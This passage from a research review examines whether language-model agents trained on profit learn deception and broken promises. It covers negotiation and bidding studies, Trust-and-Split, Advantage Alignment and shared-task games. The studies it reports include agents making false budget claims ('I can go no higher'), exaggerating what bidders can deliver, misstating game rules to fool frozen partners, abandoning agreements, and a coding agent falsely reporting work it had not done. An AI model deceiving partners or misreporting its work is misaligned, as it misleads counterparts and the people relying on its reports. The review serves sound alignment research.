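If agents learn to deceive because it increases their profit, removing their messages should remove some of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues reran the trained agents, allowing them to exchange only prices. The table shows the average price minus the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits, as a share of the surplus. A value of +0.5 means the price equals the buyer's limit.

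| Agent | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the buyer knows both limits** | | |
| Untrained | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Trained buyer, GRPO | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Trained buyer, CISPO | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| **Only the seller knows both limits** | | |
| Untrained | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Trained seller, GRPO | +0.44 | +0.47 |
| Trained seller, CISPO | +0.53 | +0.52 |

The paper concludes that trained buyers exploit the messages while trained sellers rely on aggressive offers. The sellers' prices support this, since they hardly changed without messages. But messages still helped the CISPO seller close deals, and its share of successful negotiations fell from 76% to 30% without them. They made buyers willing to keep bargaining until they accepted the price set by the seller's offers.

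For buyers the conclusion holds only in part. The CISPO buyer lost about half of its gain over the untrained model when bargaining was silent, while the GRPO buyer kept all of its gain, even though its honesty had fallen just as far. When both agents knew both limits, each trained buyer lost roughly a third of its gain in silent bargaining. The seller already knew what the buyer could pay in that condition, so the words that helped can hardly have been lies about the buyer's limit. They may have been appeals to fairness or some other kind of pressure.

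The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that profit training lowers honesty scores than that lying earns the profit. Some of the dishonesty may be a by-product of learning to make extreme offers. The model has to write something alongside these offers, and in English text they usually come with claims about tight budgets and high costs.

One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations for honesty by hand. Of the models used as judges, GPT-5.2 gave the same score 27% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 56% of the time. This was a deliberately hard test, since the researchers had picked 15 of the 20 negotiations because the judges disagreed about them. The judges are more dependable across whole experiments. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, ranked 16 sets of agents by honesty in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98). So the direction of the effect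 looks solid, but its exact size depends on which model is the judge.

The training results also come from a single small model that could not reason before writing a message. Each negotiation was a one-off, and agents remembered nothing from earlier sales, so a seller that misled a buyer lost no future business.

### A buyer that could "go no higher"

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, that did reason privately before each message. A reward is "verifiable" if a program can calculate it from the outcome, without a person or another model judging it. The model played the buyer, and its reward was its share of the surplus, 0 if there was no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the required format. The seller was a fixed copy of the model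 from before this training, and a program blocked it from selling below cost.

The buyer's behaviour went through four phases over 60 updates:

1. **Greed (0–12).** It had been opening close to its budget and learned to open far lower.
2. **Deadlock (12–20).** Its offers became so low that the seller kept refusing, and the share of deals fell.
3. **Concession (20–30).** It raised its opening offers a little, and deals recovered.
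4. **Persuasion (30–60).** It lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

By the end of training, the buyer agent captured 84% of the surplus when it reached a deal, up from 24% at the start. GPT-5.4, playing the same buyer with extended reasoning, captured 44%. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase of improvement to growing skill with words, because conversations became longer and deals did not collapse. They did not run the agent without messages, which would have tested this explanation.

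They did not measure honesty either, but two of their transcripts show a change after training. In both, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer soon offered $56, truthfully calling it "my max budget", and the seller accepted. The trained buyer began at $10, moved to $25, and then wrote, "$30? I can go no higher." The seller noted privately that the buyer had capped its offer, and accepted.

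The trained buyer's claim was a lie in the strict sense, because just before making it the model had written in its private reasoning that the seller's price of $35 was under its budget of $56 and therefore "viable". The deal gave the buyer 79% of the surplus. Early in training, when the average was much lower, an attempt like this would have scored far above the others in its group, so training would have made similar statements more likely.

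One pair of transcripts cannot show how common such claims became, and some of the claims may have come from the instructions. The trained buyer's first message asked for $10, saying it was "really tight on budget". The sample message in its prompt also asks for $10 and says "I'm tight on budget", so training may have strengthened a line that the researchers wrote.

Rewarding the outcome does not always produce a hard bargainer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate skilled negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus. It then trained them with GRPO against GPT-4.1, and the gain disappeared. Closing almost any deal could earn something while walking away earned nothing, so the models learned to close. The study did not measure honesty, but it is a reason not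 to assume that every agent trained on outcomes has learned to extract as much as it can from its partner, since what an agent learns depends on what its particular reward and opponent make profitable.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Agents can also adapt to competition without any change to the model. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had two agents bid for a contract in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile with its true costs, skills and delivery times. GPT-4o played the client and chose between the bidders based only on what they said. A second copy of GPT-4o compared every statement with the private profiles and counted the false claims.

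After one session, a bidder learned whether it had won, considered what it could have done better, and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows results for bidders whose prompts did not mention deception.

| Model | Contests won, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
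| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

After the rewriting, all six models won more often and made false claims in more of their turns. Even before it, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim. The scenarios encourage false claims because they give each bidder a profile that fails one of the client's requirements, and a bidder that admits this has little chance of winning.

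Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins when agents evolve, but the win rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The win rates from before the agents evolved come from contests with a single pitch. In these, the two bidders' win rates add up to no more than 16%, although the client was instructed to name one of them. Whatever explains this shortfall could also explain part of the later rise in win rates. Rewritten instructions may also improve a pitch in honest ways, for instance by making it address the client's needs more directly.

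A smaller test, with ten scenarios and three of the models, advised some bidders to stay truthful and others to deceive. Gemini won every contest when advised to be truthful, and Kimi won 90% when advised to deceive. But the bidders advised to be truthful still made many false claims. They did so in fewer of their turns, about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for bidders given no advice. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would fare.

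Deceptive instructions transferred better to new scenarios than honest ones. When the researchers took instructions developed in one scenario and used them in nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contest with the deceptive version, while Qwen won 67% with the honest one. A plausible reason is that a truthful pitch depends on a particular bidder's strengths, whereas "claim to meet every requirement" works in any scenario.

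### From false claims to broken promises

None of these studies measured whether agents keep their word. In the price games, agents have almost no promises to break, because a sale takes effect as soon as the two sides agree, so the seller cannot take the money and fail to ship. The only promises left are statements about the bargaining itself, such as a buyer's "I can go no higher". A buyer who breaks that promise pays more, which benefits the seller.

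The honesty scale doesn't register such breaches either. In one transcript from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, GPT-5.2 is a buyer who offers $0.90 for salt and adds, "otherwise I'll just buy from the market." The seller asks for $1.35, and the buyer raises its bid to $1.20 instead of buying from the market. It still received an honesty score of 2, the score for an agent that misleads nobody.

*Evolving Deception* comes closest to the subject of this report. The client is instructed to consider whether each bidder "explicitly" promised to meet the requirements. In one scenario, the client needs a website within 14 days, but one bidder's profile gives a minimum of 21. If that bidder promises delivery in 14 days, it is lying, because it knows it cannot keep the promise. The simulation ends when the client chooses a bidder, two weeks before the promise would be broken.

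An agent that is scored when the contract is signed has no incentive to promise a realistic delivery date. If it were scored after delivery, and the client could refuse to pay for late work, maximising profit would favour realistic dates. Developers who train sales agents on signed contracts may therefore be rewarding empty promises unintentionally.

Training should strengthen empty promises in the same way it strengthened dishonest claims in these studies, since an outcome reward reinforces a profitable empty promise just as it does a profitable false claim about costs. The trained sellers became less honest without any reward for dishonesty, so there is little reason to expect promises to be an exception.

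Repeated trading deters only the cheating that a partner can notice. A broken promise usually comes to light when the goods fail to arrive, but a buyer never finds out the lowest price the seller would have accepted, so the lie about the loaf of bread would stay hidden even if the two traded every week. Training in repeated deals could therefore teach an agent to keep its promises while still lying about its costs.

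An agent that lies about its price limit has nothing left to decide once the partner accepts, but an agent that makes a promise must still decide whether to keep it. Training can affect that later decision separately. In the alliance games of O'Neill and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partners more often than other models did but also kept more of its agreements. A fall of 0.35 or 0.72 on an honesty scale for price talk therefore cannot be converted into a rate of broken promises.

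A modest change to these markets would test whether sellers trained for profit learn to break promises. The seller would promise a certain quality, the buyer would pay, and the seller would then choose what to send, making more profit on cheaper goods. Researchers could train one seller on customers who forget everything between sales and another on customers who remember, much as agents in the game Trust-and-Split meet the same partner repeatedly. If the first seller learned to promise high quality and send the cheaper goods, and the second learned to deliver what it promised, the difference would come from the customers' memory, since both would have trained on profit alone.

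## Agents trained against each other to divide goods repeatedly

The profit-trained bargainers dealt with each partner only once. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained agents in games where the same two players meet for ten rounds and learn after each round what the other did. By the earlier calculations, this should favour cooperation, because each agent notices every breach and has later rounds at stake. Models rewarded for their own points still became greedy in every game, but they kept telling the truth in the one game with messages. A model trained against a fixed partner, however, learned to mislead that partner.

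### One round of Trust-and-Split

The game with messages is called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins, and the value of a coin depends on a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other player values each at 1. A player who sees only its own hand doesn't know which of the two it is, so the players have to talk. A round might go like this:

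1. Alice draws scissors and Bob draws paper. Scissors beat paper, so a coin is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob.
2. Each sends one message, first one player and then the other. Alice writes that she has scissors, and Bob writes that he has paper.
3. Both then propose, at the same time, how many coins they will keep.
4. If the proposals add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the program divides the coins in proportion to the proposals.
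5. Both players see the other's hand and proposal before the next round begins.

If Alice asks for *a* coins and Bob for *b*, Alice gets

10*a* / max(10, *a* + *b*).

If Alice asks for ten coins and Bob for none, Alice earns 100 points and Bob earns 0. If both ask for ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to Alice and 5 to Bob. The second outcome wastes almost half the possible points, because five coins go to Bob, who earns only one point for each.

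Asking for more brings a player more coins whatever the other player asks for, so in a single round each player does best by claiming all ten. The table shows what two strategies would earn per round on average if each player holds the winning hand half the time. A player who "yields" claims everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one. The agent's points are listed first.

| | Partner yields | Partner always claims all |
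|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Agent always claims all** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but an agent gains little by defecting. If it stops yielding to a generous partner, it gains 2.5 points per round and the partner loses 25.

A trigger strategy should therefore deter greed easily. An agent with the losing hand gains 5 points now by claiming everything. If its partner then claims everything in every later round, the agent loses 22.5 points in each of those rounds. With a discount factor of *δ*, yielding is at least as good as claiming everything if 22.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5, or *δ* is at least about 0.18. Piche and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.96, well above this threshold.

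### Greedy agents that told the truth

The researchers trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used GRPO to train each agent against copies of itself, rewarding it only for its own points. Besides Trust-and-Split, the agents played two games without messages. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, but with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the other, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls, and each could see how much the other valued them.

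All the models ended up at the greedy level in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted towards defection. In Split No-Comm, they learned to demand the maximum of every item, including items their partner valued more. The Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy level in both splitting games before falling back.

Repeated meetings give an agent a reason to cooperate only if its partner already punishes greed. GRPO does not directly train agents to punish greed, because each update treats the partner's current behaviour as part of the environment. Training reinforces greed while partners still yield, and once both agents claim everything, an agent that yields only loses points.

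Agents trained on Trust-and-Split became greedy but did not learn to lie. In the transcripts, they truthfully told each other which hand they held, and then each claimed all ten coins.

Piche and colleagues don't explain why the agents stayed honest, but the payoffs suggest a reason. Suppose an agent has the losing hand and its partner always claims all ten coins. The agent's best reply is to claim ten as well, which earns it 5 points. It earns the same 5 points whether it states its hand truthfully, lies about it or writes nonsense, because its partner will claim ten regardless.

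Honesty earned no points either, so the agents' truthfulness was probably a habit left over from their earlier training. The training objective included a small penalty for drifting from the original model's way of writing. When no points depend on the wording, this penalty favours whatever the original model tended to write. It doesn't protect honesty in general, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a similar penalty when they trained bargainers on profit, and those agents still became less honest.

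Some of those bargainers had also trained in self-play, so self-play alone does not keep agents truthful. One difference is that a seller's best price depends on what the buyer will accept, and the seller's words may affect that as long as the buyer remains somewhat credulous. In a single round of Trust-and-Split, a greedy partner does best by claiming everything, whatever it believes, so it has no use for the information in a message.

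The same training might make promises less reliable than statements about hands. Suppose that the original model usually writes, "I have paper, so I will leave the coins to you," and that training changes its moves but not its messages. The agent would still be telling the truth about its hand, but it would break its promise by claiming all ten coins. As in the earlier self-play example, the agents would go on making promises that earned them nothing. Piche and colleagues described how truthfully the agents reported their hands, but did not count promises.

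### A partner that still listened

In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights stayed fixed, and Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit it. They repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, as the partner. Qwen2.5-7B did badly at first, began to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, and then widened its lead. They ran this version only once because of the cost of using GPT-5 nano.

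The learner sometimes misstated which hand wins and proposed a split in its own favour. In the published transcripts, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano each accepted such a claim.

The next table shows what an agent with the losing hand can earn in one round with each of two partners. One partner ignores messages and always claims everything, while the other believes them and yields to any agent that says it has the winning hand.

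| What the agent does | Partner ignores messages | Partner believes messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Tells the truth and claims nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tells the truth and claims all ten coins** | 5 | 5 |
| **Claims to have the winning hand and all ten coins** | 5 | 10 |

A false claim adds 5 points if the partner believes it and nothing if the partner ignores it, so it adds 5*r* on average if the partner believes it with probability *r*. The partner held the winning hand, so it earns 0 instead of 50 when it is deceived.

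In self-play, *r* fell towards zero as both agents learned to claim everything. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano were never updated, so they kept responding to claims in each new game however often the learner had misled them. They play the same role as the trusting partner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, except that the learner misleads them with a false statement about hands instead of a false promise.

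The misstatements may not have been deliberate. A model with 7 billion parameters can get rock, paper, scissors wrong by accident. If a mistake in its own favour brings in more coins, training reinforces the mistake just as it would a lie. One could test for this by asking the trained model which hand wins when it has nothing to gain from the answer. If it answered correctly there but not in the game, the misstatements would be less likely to be honest mistakes.

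These lies were also easy to check. A lie about a hidden hand is hard to check before the round ends, but any player who knows both hands and the rules can work out which one wins. GPT-OSS-120B ran on its low reasoning setting, and in the published example it worked through the arithmetic of the split without checking whether the claim was true. More reasoning might have protected it. The result shows that a learner can find a weakness in a stronger model, but it gives less evidence of how well that model would do if it were alert to deception.

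A method learned on one partner may also fail on others. *IB-RL* (2026) calls this the static-counterpart mismatch and measures it as the agent's average reward against its training partner minus its average reward against new partners. The paper argues that an agent trained against a frozen partner specialises in that partner's predictable habits, and reports that such agents score well below their training level when they face a varied group of partners. An agent that had learned to misstate the rules to GPT-5 nano might gain little from a partner that checks the rules. It might also keep making the same false claims, because its training would not have taught it when they fail.

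### Rewarding the combined score

Rewarding each agent for both players' points is a simple way to remove the incentive for greed. In the round with Alice and Bob, leaving all the coins to Alice produces 100 points in total and splitting them equally produces 55. An agent rewarded for the total therefore earns more when the coins go to whoever values them more.

This also gives both agents a reason to be truthful. If Bob falsely claimed the winning hand and Alice yielded, Bob would earn 10 points and Alice none, for a total of 10 instead of 100. Each agent wants the other to believe its message only if the message is true, a property Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling.

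Agents trained in this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other. They averaged 49.9 points each, and the highest average a pair can reach is 50. But when Piche and colleagues paired them with agents trained to maximize their own points, the cooperative agents earned 17.5 points and their opponents earned 50.6.

The cooperators averaged 17.5 points, less than the 25 they would have earned against a partner that always claims everything if they had yielded only with the losing hand. A player with the winning hand can always secure at least five coins, worth 50 points, by asking for ten. The low average suggests that the cooperators sometimes asked for too little even with the winning hand.

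They were defenceless because they had practised with partners that shared their goal, so they had never needed to notice greed or respond to it. A developer also can't assume that every other developer will reward the combined score. A company that rewarded its agent for both sides' profit would lose money whenever that agent met one rewarded only for its own.

### Advantage Alignment

An agent would do better if it were generous to partners that are generous in return and stopped being generous to those that aren't. Piche and colleagues trained agents to do this with *Advantage Alignment*, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed for much smaller neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what its partner will do.

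The method assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own score, and that the better the partner expects a move to turn out, the more likely it is to choose that move. If the partner yielded in the last round and the agent gained from it, treating the partner well now makes yielding turn out better for the partner, so the partner becomes more likely to yield in future. If the partner was greedy, treating the partner badly makes greed less attractive.

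To turn this into a training rule, the researchers use *advantages*. An agent's advantage at round *t*, written *A*¹ₜ, is the score it went on to earn from that round onwards, minus the average in the other attempts at a game with the same hands. GRPO normally makes the agent's words and moves in round *t* more likely if *A*¹ₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces *A*¹ₜ with

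*A*¹ₜ + *βγ* · *A*²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*¹ₖ.

Here *A*²ₜ is the partner's advantage in round *t*. The sum runs over the agent's own advantages in all earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most because the discount factor *γ* is below 1. *β* sets the strength of the extra term, and when *β* = 0 the rule is ordinary GRPO.

In words, the agent gets extra credit for helping its partner if the game has been going well for the agent, and for hurting its partner if the game has been going badly:

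| How earlier rounds went for the agent | A move that helps the partner | A move that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Well** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Badly** | Less likely | More likely |

An invented case shows the effect on an agent with the losing hand that leaves all the coins to its partner. It gives up 5 points and the partner gains 50. Training divides points by 100, so if later rounds make no difference, *A*¹ₜ is −0.05 and *A*²ₜ is 0.50. Ordinary GRPO sees only the −0.05 and discourages yielding. Now let *β* be 2 and *γ* be 0.96, the values that Piche and colleagues used in this game:

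- If the weighted sum of the agent's earlier advantages is +0.2, the extra term is 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.19. The total is +0.14, so training makes yielding more likely.
- If the sum is −0.2, the extra term is about −0.19 and the total is −0.24. Training discourages yielding much more strongly than ordinary GRPO would.

DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents followed a handwritten rule to hurt any player that had broken a contract. Advantage Alignment has no such rule, so agents have to learn from its training signal when to be generous and when to retaliate.

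### Retaliation and forgiveness

Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained this way in the prisoner's dilemma learned something close to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. The language models learned a similar strategy. They cooperated with themselves and with partners that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost out in the first round and then defected too.

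In Split No-Comm, the agents reached about 86% of what full cooperation would have earned, and they lost little when paired with a greedy partner. In one published game, an agent responded to a single greedy round by claiming everything for two rounds, then returned to sharing after its partner did.

In Trust-and-Split, the agents earned high scores with themselves and with the cooperators trained on the combined score. They almost always claimed everything when their partner was greedy. In one transcript, Alice, an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, retaliated against its partner, Bob, and later forgave it. Bob claimed all ten coins in round 6 despite having the losing hand, and Alice did the same in round 7. Bob claimed nothing in round 8. In round 9, Alice had the losing hand again and left Bob all the coins.

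A single round of this kind of retaliation is enough to make lying unprofitable. An agent that falsely claims the winning hand gains at most 10 points. If its partner claims everything in the next round, the agent can expect 25 points in that round instead of 50, even if it goes back to yielding.

Piche and colleagues tested this by training a new agent with GRPO against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. Like the agent that exploited GPT-5 nano, the new agent was rewarded only for its own points, but it learned to cooperate. Both partners' weights stayed fixed during training, so freezing a partner does not alone teach the learner to cheat. GPT-5 nano kept accepting the learner's claims, whereas the Advantage Alignment agent responded to greed in ways that reduced the learner's points within the same game.

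This protection depends on what the partner can observe. Trust-and-Split reveals every hand after the round, so a player can see when its partner won coins with a false claim. If the hands stayed hidden, a player who yielded to a lie could not tell it from an honest claim. The researchers also studied only two players. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' four-player apple-harvesting game, stopping work to punish one cheat would have hurt everyone.

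### Where the training failed

Advantage Alignment didn't always work. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended with both agents always claiming everything. In Split No-Comm, two of eight runs also ended with persistently greedy agents, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. The test with a new learner used only the six agents that had learned to cooperate in Trust-and-Split, so it shows how well the method protects an agent when training succeeds.

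Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a mismatch that developed between the probabilities the model gave its words while playing and those the training program calculated for the same words. This mismatch led to bad updates, and the model's language drifted until it often failed to follow the required format.

Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment's extra term is zero once the agents have reached an equilibrium, which suggests why such runs might not recover. Two agents that always claim everything are in equilibrium, since neither can gain by yielding alone. Advantage Alignment can steer agents away from greed while their behaviour still varies, but it may have no effect once they are consistently greedy.

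The method also failed on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In all three runs, the model's outputs became much more random after about 400 training steps, and then became malformed. The researchers used the settings chosen for Qwen without adjusting them, so the failure may be due more to poor settings than to a limit of the method.

Training is sensitive to the choice of *β* even for Qwen. If *β* is too small, the agents become greedy, as they do under ordinary GRPO. If it is too large, training can reward two agents for both doing badly, because the extra term multiplies their advantages together and the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably kept agents from becoming greedy.

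They also tested whether another part of their method explained the cooperation. In half of the training games, the agent played against an earlier copy of itself, to stop it from adapting only to its latest version. When they kept these earlier copies but set *β* to zero, the agents did not learn to cooperate in any of three runs, so playing against earlier copies was not enough by itself.

A practical obstacle is that the training program needs data on the partner's rewards. These are easy to get when one laboratory trains both agents, but two competing companies would have to share their profit figures or estimate them. The agent no longer needs this information after training.

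An agent can shape its partner's behaviour without benefiting the partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used a method called ShapeLLM to train agents to influence how their opponents learn. In some games, these agents led both sides to a better result. In others, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they steered their opponents towards outcomes that maximised the agents' own scores. An agent that can predict how its partner learns could use promises to help both sides or only itself.

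### Counting promises during training

These experiments track scores over training, but not how often agents keep their promises. About a dozen searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026, and one web search, found no study that counts the promises language agents make and keep during training. The searches combined terms such as promises, commitments, agreements, lying rates and cheap talk with reinforcement learning, GRPO, self-play and training checkpoints.

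Some of the studies described earlier come close. Shi et al. and Ying et al. tracked broken announcements and false claims over time, but did not change the models' weights. Liu et al. followed a model through training, but tracked only its deals and prices.

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), teaching models to imitate the most honest of several sampled answers significantly reduced their lying, while training them to favour the company they represented did not significantly increase it. The second result suggests that training an agent to take one side doesn't always make it lie more, but the experiments covered only a few open models and a modest number of conversations, so they could have missed a small increase. The paper also warns that audits which only count lies can miss changes in how well the lies work.

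One change to Trust-and-Split could supply the missing measurements. After exchanging hands, each agent would state how many coins it would claim, and a program would compare the statement with the proposal. Researchers would save a copy of the model every 50 training steps and record how often it promised to yield, how often it kept the promise, and how much a promise changed what its partner did.

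All three numbers are necessary because agents that break the same share of promises may do so for different reasons. In self-play, broken promises might become common while their effect on the partner falls to zero, whereas against a fixed partner that treats messages as true, each broken promise should keep winning coins.

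## Agreements dropped and favours promised in shared tasks

An agent can break a promise without planning to exploit its partner. In Diplomacy, for example, a model may promise support and then write an invalid order. Similar failures occur in tasks closer to office work, where agents share supplies, write code together or staff a project. Some agents agree to a plan and then don't carry it out, and others promise things they have no authority or means to deliver.

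### Agreeing on a split and ordering something else

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models share a pool of supplies, such as 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each model had a budget and three private projects. One project, for instance, turned 1 stone and 5 wood into 9 points. The models exchanged up to five messages each and then ordered supplies. If their combined order for any material exceeded the supply, both earned nothing that round.

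Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, covering every pairing. The researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it knew both sides' projects. When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs of the same model earned 63% of the best possible joint score if they could exchange messages and 18% if they could not.

But agents often ordered something other than what they had announced. Yao and colleagues call this *agreement abandonment*, and a round counts if all of these hold:

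- An agent publicly states what it will do or avoid, such as a quantity it will take or a material it will leave alone.
- The statement is specific enough for the partner to plan around.
- The agent's final order differs materially from the statement.
- The agent did not publicly revise or withdraw the statement before ordering.

The definition is somewhat wider than a promise, because a statement like "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" can count. The partner need not have accepted anything, and misunderstandings about what a commitment meant are excluded.

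Gemini 3.1 Pro applied this definition to all 2,880 rounds:

| Result of the round | Rounds with an abandoned agreement |
|---|---|
| Best possible joint score | 7.4% |
| Within supply, but a lower score | 20.8% |
| Orders exceeded supply | 41.7% |
| **All rounds** | **17.1%** |

These are shares of rounds, not of promises, so they are not comparable with the rates from Diplomacy. Gemini's labels had moderate to good agreement with human labels on 40 rounds (a kappa of 0.63). The researchers give a separate rate for only one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which abandoned agreements in 14.8% of rounds.

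### How the agreements got lost

Yao and colleagues think agents often fail to treat what they agreed in conversation as a limit on what they can order. They describe two patterns.

In *proposer amnesia*, an agent forgets its own proposal. One agent offered to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted, and each would have earned 9 points. When ordering, the proposer planned afresh, saw that 10 wood would earn it 18 points, and ordered all 10. The partner had ordered its 2 wood, so both earned nothing. The researchers say the proposer did not refer to the agreement in its reasoning. But it assumed the partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so it remembered at least part of the conversation.

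In *self-commitment abandonment*, an agent drops its plan when it notices a more profitable one. For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take 6 stone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to take the other 4. After Claude had ordered, Qwen calculated that 10 stone would earn 27 points. It ordered all 10 and suggested that Claude use "the remaining stone", although none remained. Both agents earned nothing as a result, whereas Qwen would have earned 18 points by keeping the agreement.

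Both agents wanted more for themselves, but neither had a workable plan to exploit its partner, because each forgot that the partner's order would use up some of the supply. Other cases look more deliberate. In one that the researchers give as an example of agreement abandonment, an agent wrote privately that its partner had lied in the previous round. It then told the partner it was leaning towards fibre, and ordered none. The instructions may have encouraged such behaviour, since their sample reply includes the private thought "They might want gold. I should bluff." Yao and colleagues leave separating lapses from rational defection to future work.

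One repair, tested in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, was to show both agents each other's projects from the start. Rounds in which the agents held incompatible beliefs about the task fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, and rounds in which orders exceeded supply fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. Abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. So for this pair, ignorance of the partner's needs was not the main reason for abandoning agreements.

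In small tests with Qwen and Claude, telling agents to share their project details first reduced the share of rounds with excessive orders from 28.7% to 17.5%, while telling them to reason about their partner's goals made them reach the best joint score less often. The researchers did not report how either instruction affected abandoned agreements.

### Broken promises with nothing to gain

Agents also drop commitments when their interests don't conflict. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents add different features to the same program, each in its own copy, and can message each other as they work. They succeed only if both features work once a script has merged the copies, so neither benefits from letting the other down. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

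The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 32% of them to agents that did not keep their commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent's partner had relied on the report and could not see the agent's copy of the code to verify it.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied an office chat assistant that had promised, in words the researchers wrote for it, to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room once an agenda was final. In runs without a company policy on cancellations, six models failed to act 8% to 64% of the time even when nobody cancelled the request. Some of these failures were reasonable, because one of the six types of task asked the assistant to post an announcement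 without supplying the text, and some models asked for the text instead. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 17% of runs, or about one in six, so this type of task could account for all its failures.

Qwen3.5-9B often made the opposite mistake. When the person who had asked for a room cancelled, it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." It then booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda was ready. Across all task types, it carried out the original request in 69% of runs with a cancellation. An assistant gains nothing from an unwanted booking, so it had probably lost track of the cancellation. Letting agents keep their own list of commitments stopped this error in four of the five models tested, but this doesn't show that a list would stop agents from dropping promises that still stand.

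### Telling a lapse from a strategy

Payoffs can help distinguish strategy from forgetfulness, because a strategic agent should break promises mainly when it expects to gain, whereas a forgetful one will also break them when doing so hurts it. In the game with shared supplies, about 190 of the 492 rounds with abandoned agreements ended with both agents earning nothing. The other 300 or so are the best place to look for strategy, because they stayed within supply and some of the breaches may have benefited the agent that broke the agreement. The agents' private notes may show whether they planned a breach, although finding no plan there proves little, as with the models that rarely mentioned their announcements.

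Sometimes the agent may not have understood what it was promising. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes repeated games in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected. In another case, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. Asking an agent what each option does before it makes a promise would help rule out this confusion.

A more direct test would be to have a program fill in the agreed order and let the agent change it. An agent that had forgotten the agreement would probably leave the order alone, while one that wanted to break it would have to change the order. If most breaches disappeared, they were probably due to forgetting.

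None of these studies trained the agents it tested, so we can only reason about whether rewarding task completion would produce such lapses. In the example with the wood, keeping the agreement earned 9 points. Ordering all 10 units would earn 18 points if the partner ordered no wood, and nothing otherwise. If *s* is the probability that the partner orders no wood, breaking the agreement earns 18*s* points on average, which is more than 9 only if *s* is above 1/2. The partner needed wood for its own project, so *s* was low, and training on the outcome should teach the agent to keep this agreement.

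The same applies to the coding agents if training rewards them only when both features work. But if each agent's reward depends only on its own feature, an agent loses no reward by forgetting a check that only its partner needs, and it saves some work. Such a reward could cause harm without encouraging forgetting, because it would give the agent no reason to remember.

### Favours promised in someone else's name

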